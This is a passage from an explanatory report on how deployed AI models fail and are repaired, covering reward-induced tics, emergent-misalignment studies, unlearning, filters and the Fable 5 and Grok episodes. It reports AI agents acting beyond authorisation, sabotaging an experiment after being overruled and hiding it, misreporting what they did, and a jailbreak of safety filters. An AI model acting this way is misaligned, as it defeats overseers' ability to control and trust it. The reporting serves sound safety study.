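OpenAI compared answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI had meant to reward playfulness but unintentionally rewarded creature metaphors too, evidently because they scored well as playfulness.

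The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI also describes a loop that could spread the habit further. The model writes answers with goblins in them, some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training makes goblins even more likely. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and the investigators found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too.

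OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to talk about them unless they were relevant. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* recounts that *Wired* reported the instruction before the public had an explanation.

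The episode did little harm, and the word "goblin" is unusually easy to count. The company still took months to trace the fault, even though it had the weights, the training records and the reward scores. A slight tendency to recommend one kind of mortgage would be harder to detect, because there would be no single word to search for.

### Narrow training, broad effects

The goblin reward spread the behaviour it had rewarded, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training could also produce behaviour that appeared nowhere in the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security hole. When they asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers recommended violence as a way to make money quickly or argued for eradicating humanity. A version trained on secure code did not behave this way. The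 researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions it had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6% of the time on 48 questions it had registered in advance.

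Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated correct and incorrect answers in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set separately. Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, and the correct sets did not. When the model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

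Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving inaccurate answers. It became misaligned on unrelated questions too, even though its only feedback was a score for each answer, with no examples of bad behaviour to copy. They suspect that the model had already learned something like a villain's role from ordinary text, and that the narrow training strengthened it. In GPT-4o, they found a pattern of internal activity that increased after training on wrong answers. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

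If this is right, a developer is choosing among characters as well as behaviours, because rewarding one kind of bad answer can bring in the other traits of a character who would give it. The effect seems fairly easy to reverse, at least when the developer knows about it. OpenAI reports in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) that training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment score down to 0%.

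Later studies disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, with different random starting points. Only two models became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Saved copies from the training runs showed that the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models that found rates well under 1%.

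Training a model on bad advice seems to cause broader misalignment more often than training it on bad code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, out of 1,344 answers each.

The broadest comparison is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, using 3,202 test items. They left out items on the subject of the training, because a model trained to give bad medical advice shows nothing surprising by giving more of it. For each kind of behaviour, they calculated

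(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model went as wrong as it possibly could. The average ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost some of its general ability, which may account for part of its score, and the method of fine-tuning may simply have had less grip on Qwen's unusual design. The researchers found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion weights, so this says little about Schreiber and Goldstein's finding for the largest ones.

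They also found that the usual test can miss a change altogether. Models trained on insecure code had become measurably more discriminatory, but they scored zero, on average, on the original eight questions. A developer that relied on those questions would have concluded that the models' behaviour hadn't changed. The exact figures could shift, because each model had only one training run per dataset and AI judges did the scoring.

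These experiments don't show that ordinary fine-tuning makes models broadly misaligned, because most of them trained models on deliberately bad answers. When Wang and colleagues used data written naturally by people, they saw broad misalignment only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or had already been slightly misaligned. The practical risk for the bank is training an open-weight model on past refund decisions that contain many wrong answers. That could affect the model's behaviour on other subjects too, and tests that covered only refunds would not reveal it.

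### Finishing the job and staying within bounds

By 2026 developers were training models to work as agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks and make many decisions along the way. Developers want an agent to persist when it meets an obstacle but to stop when the next step needs permission. These two aims can conflict in training, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it had shelved the release because the model failed its internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also criticised the model for not accurately disclosing what it had done in some tests.

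According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is complete. But it sometimes carried on without asking the user, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. The cause may have been a reward that counted finished tasks and gave too little weight to permission, but this is only a guess. OpenAI said it still had to investigate.

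Unlike the fault in the GPT-4o update, this one turned up before release, in tests that measured the relevant behaviour. The press accounts give no rates, so it is not clear how much worse the model was than its predecessor or how close it came to passing.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) do give counts in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a study on Anthropic's research blog. They placed models from six companies in simulated workplaces and looked for serious failures. In one simulation, the model is a research agent at an AI company. Its colleagues plan an experiment that will remove part of another model's ability to report on itself. The agent has objected, and the project lead has overruled it.

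In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the training program would load a saved file without checking it. Gemini replaced the file's contents with zeros, so the experiment ran for three hours and did nothing. Gemini then reported success, and disclosed the change only when the project lead asked directly whether anything was missing from its summary.

In 240 runs across 12 models, the models interfered without permission in 100 and hid it in 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid it in one run, and no other model hid any interference. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the work in 13 of its 20 runs but told the team.

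The researchers adjusted the scenario behind these figures to bring out failures, especially in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn against using it to rank models. In 12 of Gemini's 20 runs, its output included a remark that the situation might be a test, and the model may have behaved differently for that reason.

Another simulation shows why obedience alone is a poor measure of control. The founder of a failing company asks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to help him close it down. The files show a $35,000 payment to him that investors don't know about. In one run, the model sent investors a notice with his misleading figures and removed the payment from a spreadsheet at his request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board's minutes. In another run, it secretly warned the investors after he had told it to stop acting. A developer would presumably have wanted it to decline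 and say so. It refused to send the notice in at least one other run, so the same model in the same scenario could be too obedient, too independent or about right.

### What is known about rates

Most people who use these models find that they usually do as asked, and the evidence above does not contradict that experience. Researchers built most of these tests to find failures, and the prompts in OpenAI's tests against its Model Spec were not a sample of everyday requests. Even in the sabotage scenario, the models left the experiment alone or openly refused in 140 of 240 runs.

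A failure rate for everyday use would be harder to produce. Someone would have to draw a fair sample of real conversations, decide what each user and business had instructed, and judge whether the model had complied. The result would hold only for one version, with one system prompt and one set of tools. According to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute has a figure for a narrower setting, its cybersecurity trials, where agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions without authorisation in 10 of 122 runs. The institute noted that some tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as set, which encouraged the agents to look for workarounds.

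A low failure rate can still matter. If 500 million people each sent one message a week and the model went wrong once in 10,000 messages, 50,000 people would get a bad answer every week. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If an agent stays within its limits at 99% of steps, and each step is independent, it would complete 100 steps without a breach only about 37% of the time.

Small tests cannot establish rates this low. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that has no failures in 20 runs could still fail up to about 14% of the time. If the bank asks its assistant 300 questions about refunds and finds no mistakes, the true error rate for such questions could still be as high as about 1%.

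## How a deployed model is patched and what a patch cannot show

Suppose the bank's tests find that the assistant wrongly tells some customers that overdraft fees are never refundable. The bank and the developer can fix this in several ways, which the table lists roughly by speed, although retraining a filter often takes longer than a rollback.

| Repair | What changes | Time needed | What else it may disturb | Does it remove the behaviour? |
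|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the prompt | The text the model reads before each question | Minutes to hours | Answers to other questions | No, it makes the behaviour less likely |
| Add or retrain a filter | A separate program | Hours for a simple rule, weeks to retrain | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | No, it blocks the behaviour |
| Roll back | The whole weights file | About a day | Every improvement since the earlier version | Yes, if the earlier version never had it |
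| Fine-tune | Some or all of the weights | Hours for a small model, longer for a large one, plus testing | Potentially any other behaviour | Sometimes, but it may only suppress it |
| Edit or remove knowledge | Weights that affect the target | Similar to fine-tuning | Related knowledge | Often it only suppresses it |
| Retire the model | Which model answers | Hours to switch off, months for customers to adapt | Everything customers built on the model | Yes, except in copies elsewhere |

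Anyone who relies on a patch needs to know whether it removed the behaviour or only blocked it. A behaviour that is still in the weights can come back if the block fails or if somebody runs the model without the block.

### Prompts made of words and prompts made of numbers

An edited system prompt takes effect with the next message. OpenAI used one to counter GPT-4o's flattery and another to counter Codex's mentions of goblins, but neither edit changed the weights behind these habits. The bank could correct its refund answer the same way, though the fix might not work in Polish.

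Instructing a model to be safe can have surprisingly little effect. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Each model answered each prompt 25 times and failed the prompt if any answer was toxic. Llama-2 failed 99.2% of the prompts without any added instruction and 83.1% with "Generate safe responses" in front. This was a severe test of models without safety modifications, and a commercial assistant would probably follow the instruction better.

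The researchers then tried a "policy patch", a prompt made of numbers. A model first turns every token into a list of numbers, and the patch adds 50 extra lists, which correspond to no actual words, in front of the user's text. Training adjusts these lists and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In the first stage, the patched model learns to copy answers from a safer model. The second stage uses pairs of answers, a safe one from the safer model and a toxic one from the original, and trains the patched model to make the safe one more likely.

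For a model with 7 billion weights, the patch took 1.7 hours to train and occupies 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the model. A developer could send it to a customer on a closed network, who could attach it and then remove it if it caused trouble. The patch cut Llama-2's failure rate from 99.2% to 12.5%, below the 46.7% rate of the safer model it had copied. On Llama-3, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 45.8%, and the text became less fluent by the study's measure.

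Ordinary software accumulates hundreds of patches. Arif and colleagues tried to combine two on Llama-2, one for toxicity and one for gender bias. The toxicity patch alone left a toxicity failure rate of 43%. Averaging the two patches returned the rate to 100%, and training the bias patch on top of the toxicity patch and attaching both gave a rate of 83%. The best compromise came from training the toxicity patch further on bias while repeating some of the toxicity examples. This nearly eliminated gendered language but raised the toxicity failure rate from 43% to 58%.

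With only the bias patch applied, the model produced no toxic answers, but its text became highly repetitive. The researchers therefore did not count this as an improvement, though a developer who measured only toxicity would have. The researchers recommend policy patches as a stopgap between major releases, alongside full safety training.

### Filters

A filter does not make the model any less capable of producing the bad answer, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the filter. On a hosted model, though, the developer can keep improving the filter without changing anything else.

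Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such improvement. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its filter sent almost every biology question to a less capable model, including questions from people asking what their lab results meant. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses, asked experts to comment, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the filter. It then checked that the filter still caught harmful requests. In its tests, the number of biology questions sent to the less capable model fell by about 85%.

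Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, because a filter that let all of them through would also miss more of the harmful ones. The company has adjusted its filters to block more of these requests at some times and fewer at others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that a cybersecurity filter added to the model in June flagged more harmless coding requests than before. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might get more false positives while the company refined its filters. By September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Even so, Anthropic says that the filters on the newer Fable 5.1 are more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

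The longest published record concerns filters against requests for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation of these filters cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's protections from 86% to 4.4%. The filters increased computing costs by 23.7% and refused ordinary requests more often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports additional refusals in 0.38% of a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19.

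The next generation works in two stages. The first check needs very little computation because it uses internal activity the model already produces, and it sends anything suspicious to a stronger filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a month-long trial on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the first check sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger filter and the whole system refused 0.05%. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computation required. Its testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat the system over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability.

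These figures come from the company, which treated the 0.05% as harmless requests, although a few may have deserved refusal. Still, attacks succeeded less often, and cost and unnecessary refusals also fell, which is unusual for a safety measure.

Filters can also distort outsiders' measurements of a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's safeguards lowered its score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. On another test, the filters diverted some tasks to an older model, which did worse on them. Scores measured with the filters on may be out of date as soon as Anthropic retrains a filter, but testing without them would measure a model the public cannot use.

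### Going back to an earlier version

A major advantage of a rollback over other repairs is that people have already used the restored version. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, it returned to an earlier one whose faults it largely knew.

A rollback also brings back old faults. If the withdrawn version had corrected the refund answer, the bank's assistant would start getting it wrong again. The bank may meanwhile have rewritten its prompt to suit the new version, and the old one may respond to that prompt differently. A rollback also requires a good version to return to, and when a fault has built up over several releases, the last good version may be old. To get rid of the goblins this way, OpenAI would have had to return to a version from before GPT-5.1 and lose every improvement made since.

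### Steering and fine-tuning

A developer that wants to keep the new version but correct one behaviour can intervene in the model's internal activity while it runs. In activation steering, researchers find a pattern of activity that goes with a behaviour, such as refusing, and strengthen or weaken that pattern without changing the weights. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this method is precise.

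To find real faults to repair, they first put 15,314 harmful prompts to eight open models and looked for cases where a model gave usable help. After automatic screening and manual review, they kept 50 failures for each model, mostly about weapons, cybercrime and fraud.

The researchers then repaired the failures and tested how the repairs affected related prompts. For each failure, another model wrote 29 such prompts. Nineteen asked for the same harmful thing in different words, in translation or with different spelling and punctuation. Five kept the form of the original question but asked for something harmless. The last five used the alarming words for an innocent purpose. At a bank, for example, the harmful request might ask for help copying other people's cards, while a harmless one might come from a customer asking how thieves copy cards so that she can protect hers.

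A good repair makes the model refuse the harmful versions and leaves it answering the harmless ones. The researchers tried four steering methods on four models with between 3 and 8 billion weights, and also gave each model MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. These are some of the results, in per cent, with the change in MMLU in percentage points:

| Method and model | Harmful versions refused, before → after | Harmless neighbours answered, before → after | Change in MMLU |
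|---|---|---|---|
| CAST, Llama 8B | 31.2 → 81.5 | 97.1 → 70.8 | −0.07 |
| CAST, Gemma 4B | 18.2 → 58.5 | 98.8 → 76.8 | −0.52 |
| AST, Gemma 4B | 18.2 → 87.1 | 98.8 → 28.4 | −17.20 |
| AlphaSteer, Qwen 3B | 40.1 → 92.5 | 98.6 → 94.2 | −4.88 |
| AdaSteer, Mistral 7B | 32.2 → 77.2 | 99.2 → 96.0 | −11.85 |

CAST barely changed MMLU scores, but it raised refusals of harmless neighbours by 26.3 points on Llama and 22.0 on Gemma. A developer that checked only the original failures and MMLU would have approved the patch. With AdaSteer, Mistral still answered almost all the harmless neighbours but lost nearly 12 points on MMLU, which a test of the neighbours alone would have missed.

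The kind of damage varied too. AlphaSteer made Llama refuse harmless questions mainly because they had the same form as the harmful one, and CAST made Gemma refuse them mainly because they shared its words. The scores record only whether a model refused, so an unhelpful answer to a harmless question counted as a success. Most of the models were small, and results depended on how the researchers tuned each method. The results show which tests a commercial developer should be able to produce, but they don't prove that its patches do the same damage.

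Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves and can be quick. Arif and colleagues trained a small set of added weights to reduce toxicity in a 7-billion-weight model in 2.0 to 2.3 hours. Fine-tuning may also need few examples, as when OpenAI repaired its insecure-code model. Collecting the right examples and testing the result usually take longer than the training, because the adjustment can also change behaviour on subjects nobody meant to affect.

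When fine-tuning stops a model from giving a wrong answer, the model may have lost the tendency, or it may have learned not to show it in situations like those in the training examples. In some experiments, behaviours that researchers had deliberately put into models survived later safety training. The best evidence on how often something remains comes from attempts to make models forget.

### Removing knowledge from the weights

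Suppose the developer's training data included an old news report that named one of the bank's customers and described her debts. She asks the developer to remove it. Deleting the report from the training data doesn't change the weights, and retraining the whole model without it would cost far too much.

Unlearning is the attempt to get the same result by adjusting the finished model. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, write the usual aim as making this quantity as small as possible:

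L_retain − λ × L_forget

L, the loss, measures how badly the model predicts a text. The developer wants a low loss on everything the model should keep and a high loss on the news report, and λ sets the balance between the two. This balance is hard to get right. In one of the team's tests, a method that did nothing to protect other knowledge left the model scoring zero on both the news articles it was supposed to forget and the ones it was supposed to keep.

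Model editing has a narrower aim, such as changing the name the model gives for the bank's chief executive. The developer finds the units or weights that most affect the answer and alters them. Arif and colleagues observe that interventions on selected units often produce narrow, brittle changes. The edited model might give the new name when a customer asks for it but still put the old one at the bottom of a letter it writes.

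Unlearned knowledge can return without anyone trying to recover it. Companies often compress a model before deployment by rounding its weights, which makes it cheaper to run. In 4-bit rounding, software divides the range of a block of weights into a few evenly spaced levels and moves every weight to the nearest one. The distance between levels is

Δ = (largest weight in the block, ignoring sign) / 7

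If the largest weight is 0.70, the rounding levels are 0.10 apart. If unlearning moves another weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary unlearning often makes changes too small to remain after this rounding.

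Wang and colleagues measured the effect on models that had unlearned a set of BBC news articles. On average, the models had about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the articles before 4-bit compression and about 54% after it. The team thinks that unlearning leaves a model's weights in a state where small changes in almost any direction bring the knowledge back.

Their remedy simulates the rounding during unlearning and changes only the layers that matter most for forgetting. With one unlearning method, the score for knowledge of the articles was 28.9 before compression, 50.1 after ordinary compression and 28.3 with the remedy. The remedy helped much less with word-for-word recall, which scored zero before compression, 25.0 after ordinary compression and 21.1 with the remedy.

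Other methods do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a word-for-word score of only 5.79 after compression on the same kind of news test, although its knowledge score rose from about 19 to 29. Results also depend on what is being removed. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that removing specific content was much less stable under compression than removing hazardous knowledge.

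Later training can also undo unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how a model tends to recover forgotten content when it is fine-tuned on separate, harmless data. A bank that trained an unlearned model on its own refund decisions could therefore restore content the bank had never seen. Indirect questions can expose removed knowledge too. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning methods, and the models mostly revealed more of the removed knowledge when questions required several steps of reasoning. A test made of simple questions would have missed much of what remained.

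Part of this risk may be predictable. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scored how accessible the removed knowledge still was inside each unlearned model before any retraining. Models with higher scores needed fewer training steps to recover it, with a correlation of −0.70. The score still helped predict recovery after the researchers controlled for the usual measures of forgetting and usefulness, but much more weakly. It could identify vulnerable models but not which facts would return. One explanation, from earlier work the paper cites, is that unlearning disables a shared route to many stored facts without erasing each fact, so a little retraining would reopen the route.

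Unlearning methods with similar scores for forgetting can change a model in very different ways. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compared 12 methods on four models. They measured how far each method changed the model's sensitivity to the text it should forget, to related text it should keep and to unrelated text. In one test, the methods were meant to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from a model with 8 billion weights. Three methods changed almost nothing. A fourth, called RMU, shifted the model by about 7% on the text it should forget and 6% on related text, but the difference was within the margin of error. General text was unaffected, but by a standard measure the model became about a hundred times worse at predicting legitimate text from the same fields. The researchers warn that even a large internal change doesn't prove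 that the knowledge has gone.

For the customer in the news report, the developer could truthfully say that it had run an unlearning procedure and that the model no longer answered questions about her debts. That would be a weaker claim than saying it had deleted the information.

### Retiring the model

A developer that hosts its own model can switch it off. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for every user on the day a US government order took effect. Switching off a hosted model deals with all its faults at once, including those nobody has found.

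The customers still need their questions answered, so the bank needs a replacement model. The replacement will have its own faults, and the bank will have to test the prompt, filters and tools again with it. Some businesses will have built so much around the old model that they need months to switch. This is one reason developers usually announce retirements in advance and keep a model they know is flawed in service for a while.

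### Small rates at large scale

After any of these repairs, the developer will test the model and may find nothing wrong. Say it runs 3,000 tests that fairly represent real use, and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting 3,000 clean results in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The usual upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

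At 100 million requests a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 100,000 failures daily. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't rule out 100,000. To lower the bound to 100 failures a day, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

A person or a program also has to judge the answers. The automatic grader in *PatchBench* agreed with human judges on 92.6% of a sample of 202 responses, which is good for this kind of work. But a grader with that error rate would misjudge about 220 answers in 3,000, far more than the three failures the developer is trying to rule out. The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Engineers who have just repaired a fault tend to test the wordings that people complained about, which the patch is most likely to have fixed.

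Filters run into a different problem, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. On a day with 100 million requests:

- Harmful requests: 100,000,000 / 100,000 = 1,000
- Harmful requests that get through: 5% of 1,000 = 50
- Harmless requests refused: 0.1% of 99,999,000 ≈ 100,000

The filter stops 950 harmful requests and refuses about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the requests it blocks are harmful. A stricter filter would stop some of the remaining 50 harmful requests but would also block more harmless ones. Even a filter that wrongly blocked only 0.05% of harmless requests would block 50,000 of them a day. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, makes each of these mistakes less serious because the user still gets a reply.

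Whether 50 a day is acceptable depends on what the requests are for. That many rude poems would hardly matter, but that many workable sets of instructions for a weapon would be dangerous.

### How far repeated repair can go

The best argument for patching is that hosted models are easier to correct than almost any other product. When a developer repairs the model on its own servers, every customer using that version gets the repair, including those who would never have installed an update. If the repair makes things worse, the developer can withdraw it just as quickly.

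Several imperfect layers can also do much better than one. If a second filter independently caught 95% of the 50 harmful requests that got past the first, only two or three would remain. Real filters are not fully independent, since a request that gets past one may well get past another, but Anthropic found that its internal check and its external filter tended to catch different things. In Anthropic's two-stage system, the stronger filter runs only on requests that the cheap check flags. This saves money and blocks fewer harmless requests, but if the cheap check misses a harmful request, the stronger filter never runs on it.

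Repetition also helps. Successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%, and unnecessary refusals later fell too, because developers built a filter, found where it failed and built a better one. A developer can also keep the test that exposed each fault and run it on every later version, so that an old mistake is less likely to return unnoticed.

This works well for faults like the bank's refund error. Customers ask about refunds every day, the right answer is in the bank's policy, and nobody is trying to make the assistant get it wrong. The bank can write several hundred versions of the question in the languages its customers use, repair the assistant until it answers them correctly, and then check that answers about mortgages and card fraud haven't changed. Errors will probably remain in unusual cases, but they will be few, and the bank can refund the customers affected.

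Patching is much weaker against failures that nobody has thought to test for or that appear only under unusual conditions. It is weaker still against people who look for failures on purpose. An ordinary user would hardly ever encounter a vulnerability found once in 198,000 attempts, but an attacker needs to find it only once and can then tell others. A repair on the developer's servers also doesn't fix copies of the model elsewhere.

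## Patches as a remedy for regulators

A regulator that learns of a fault in a deployed model can order the company to withdraw the model, or it can accept a patch. A patch lets people keep using the service, but the regulator then needs a way to check whether the patch worked.

Suppose a financial regulator forbids the bank's assistant to discuss overdraft fees until it stops giving customers the wrong answer about refunds. A complete remedy would have five steps:

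1. Someone reports the fault, in this case customers who were told they could not have their £25 back.
2. The regulator names a standard. For example, the assistant must state the refund policy correctly in 995 of 1,000 test conversations, in every language the bank serves.
3. The bank or the developer changes the system.
4. Someone tests the change, ideally an outside firm using questions the bank has not seen.
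5. The regulator lifts the ban.

Without a standard, nobody can say whether the assistant has passed. Real cases have gone wrong at different steps.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters against dangerous cybersecurity requests, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Within days the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers reported prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

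Officials spent hours on the morning of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

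Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, issued the order under export-control law. Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were needed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

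The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's explanation in a post on X. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports his claim that Anthropic's chief executive had refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks also said that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the fault, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. If the Anthropic source was right about the 90 minutes, though, the company only had time to withdraw the model, because retraining a filter takes much longer.

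Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether there was a fault worth fixing. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later gave the same task to eight other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. On that evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models.

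Officials also had a reasonable worry that if American researchers could get round the filters within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop, a security news site. The filters were the main difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a small gap in them might have led to a larger one. But the security experts CyberScoop cites said nobody had shown such a gap, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar case in an open letter.

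On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what the government's standard was. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), which Representative Sam Liccardo's office published, asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and whether other models had the same capability. It also asked what criteria Anthropic would have to meet for the department to lift the restriction, and who would decide.

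The department eased the restriction in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to approved organisations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could control who used it.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the filter blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, tried both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

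The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to service the next day. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future model releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

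The process lacked a standard for judging the filter. The commitments concern Anthropic's future conduct and set no pass mark. The 99% figure covers one technique, so it is little guide to how the filter would perform against an attacker who varies that technique. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were also extraordinarily strong, its tests don't explain why the model was too dangerous on 12 June and acceptable on 30 June. Outsiders can't easily look for an explanation in CAISI's own work either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the office had only a peripheral role in the decision to impose the controls, and that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models.

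Anthropic has since drafted a standard of its own with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft, which Anthropic calls the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

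The scores produce a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops and the level is 0. Anthropic gives the example of a model tricked into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could have found the flaw, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

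If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's jailbreak would presumably score 0 too. That score may well be correct, but a government that adopted the scale would be judging Anthropic's faults by a rule that Anthropic helped write after a dispute about one of those faults.

### Grok's sexualised images

In the Grok affair, journalists tested the fix that the company announced. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI. People can use it through a public account on Musk's social network, X, or talk to it privately. In early January 2026, it was turning users' photographs of real people into sexualised images in response to prompts as simple as "remove her clothes". The German broadcaster DW cites an analysis of more than 20,000 Grok images by AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit. More than half showed people in "minimal attire", mostly women, and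 2% showed people who appeared to be minors.

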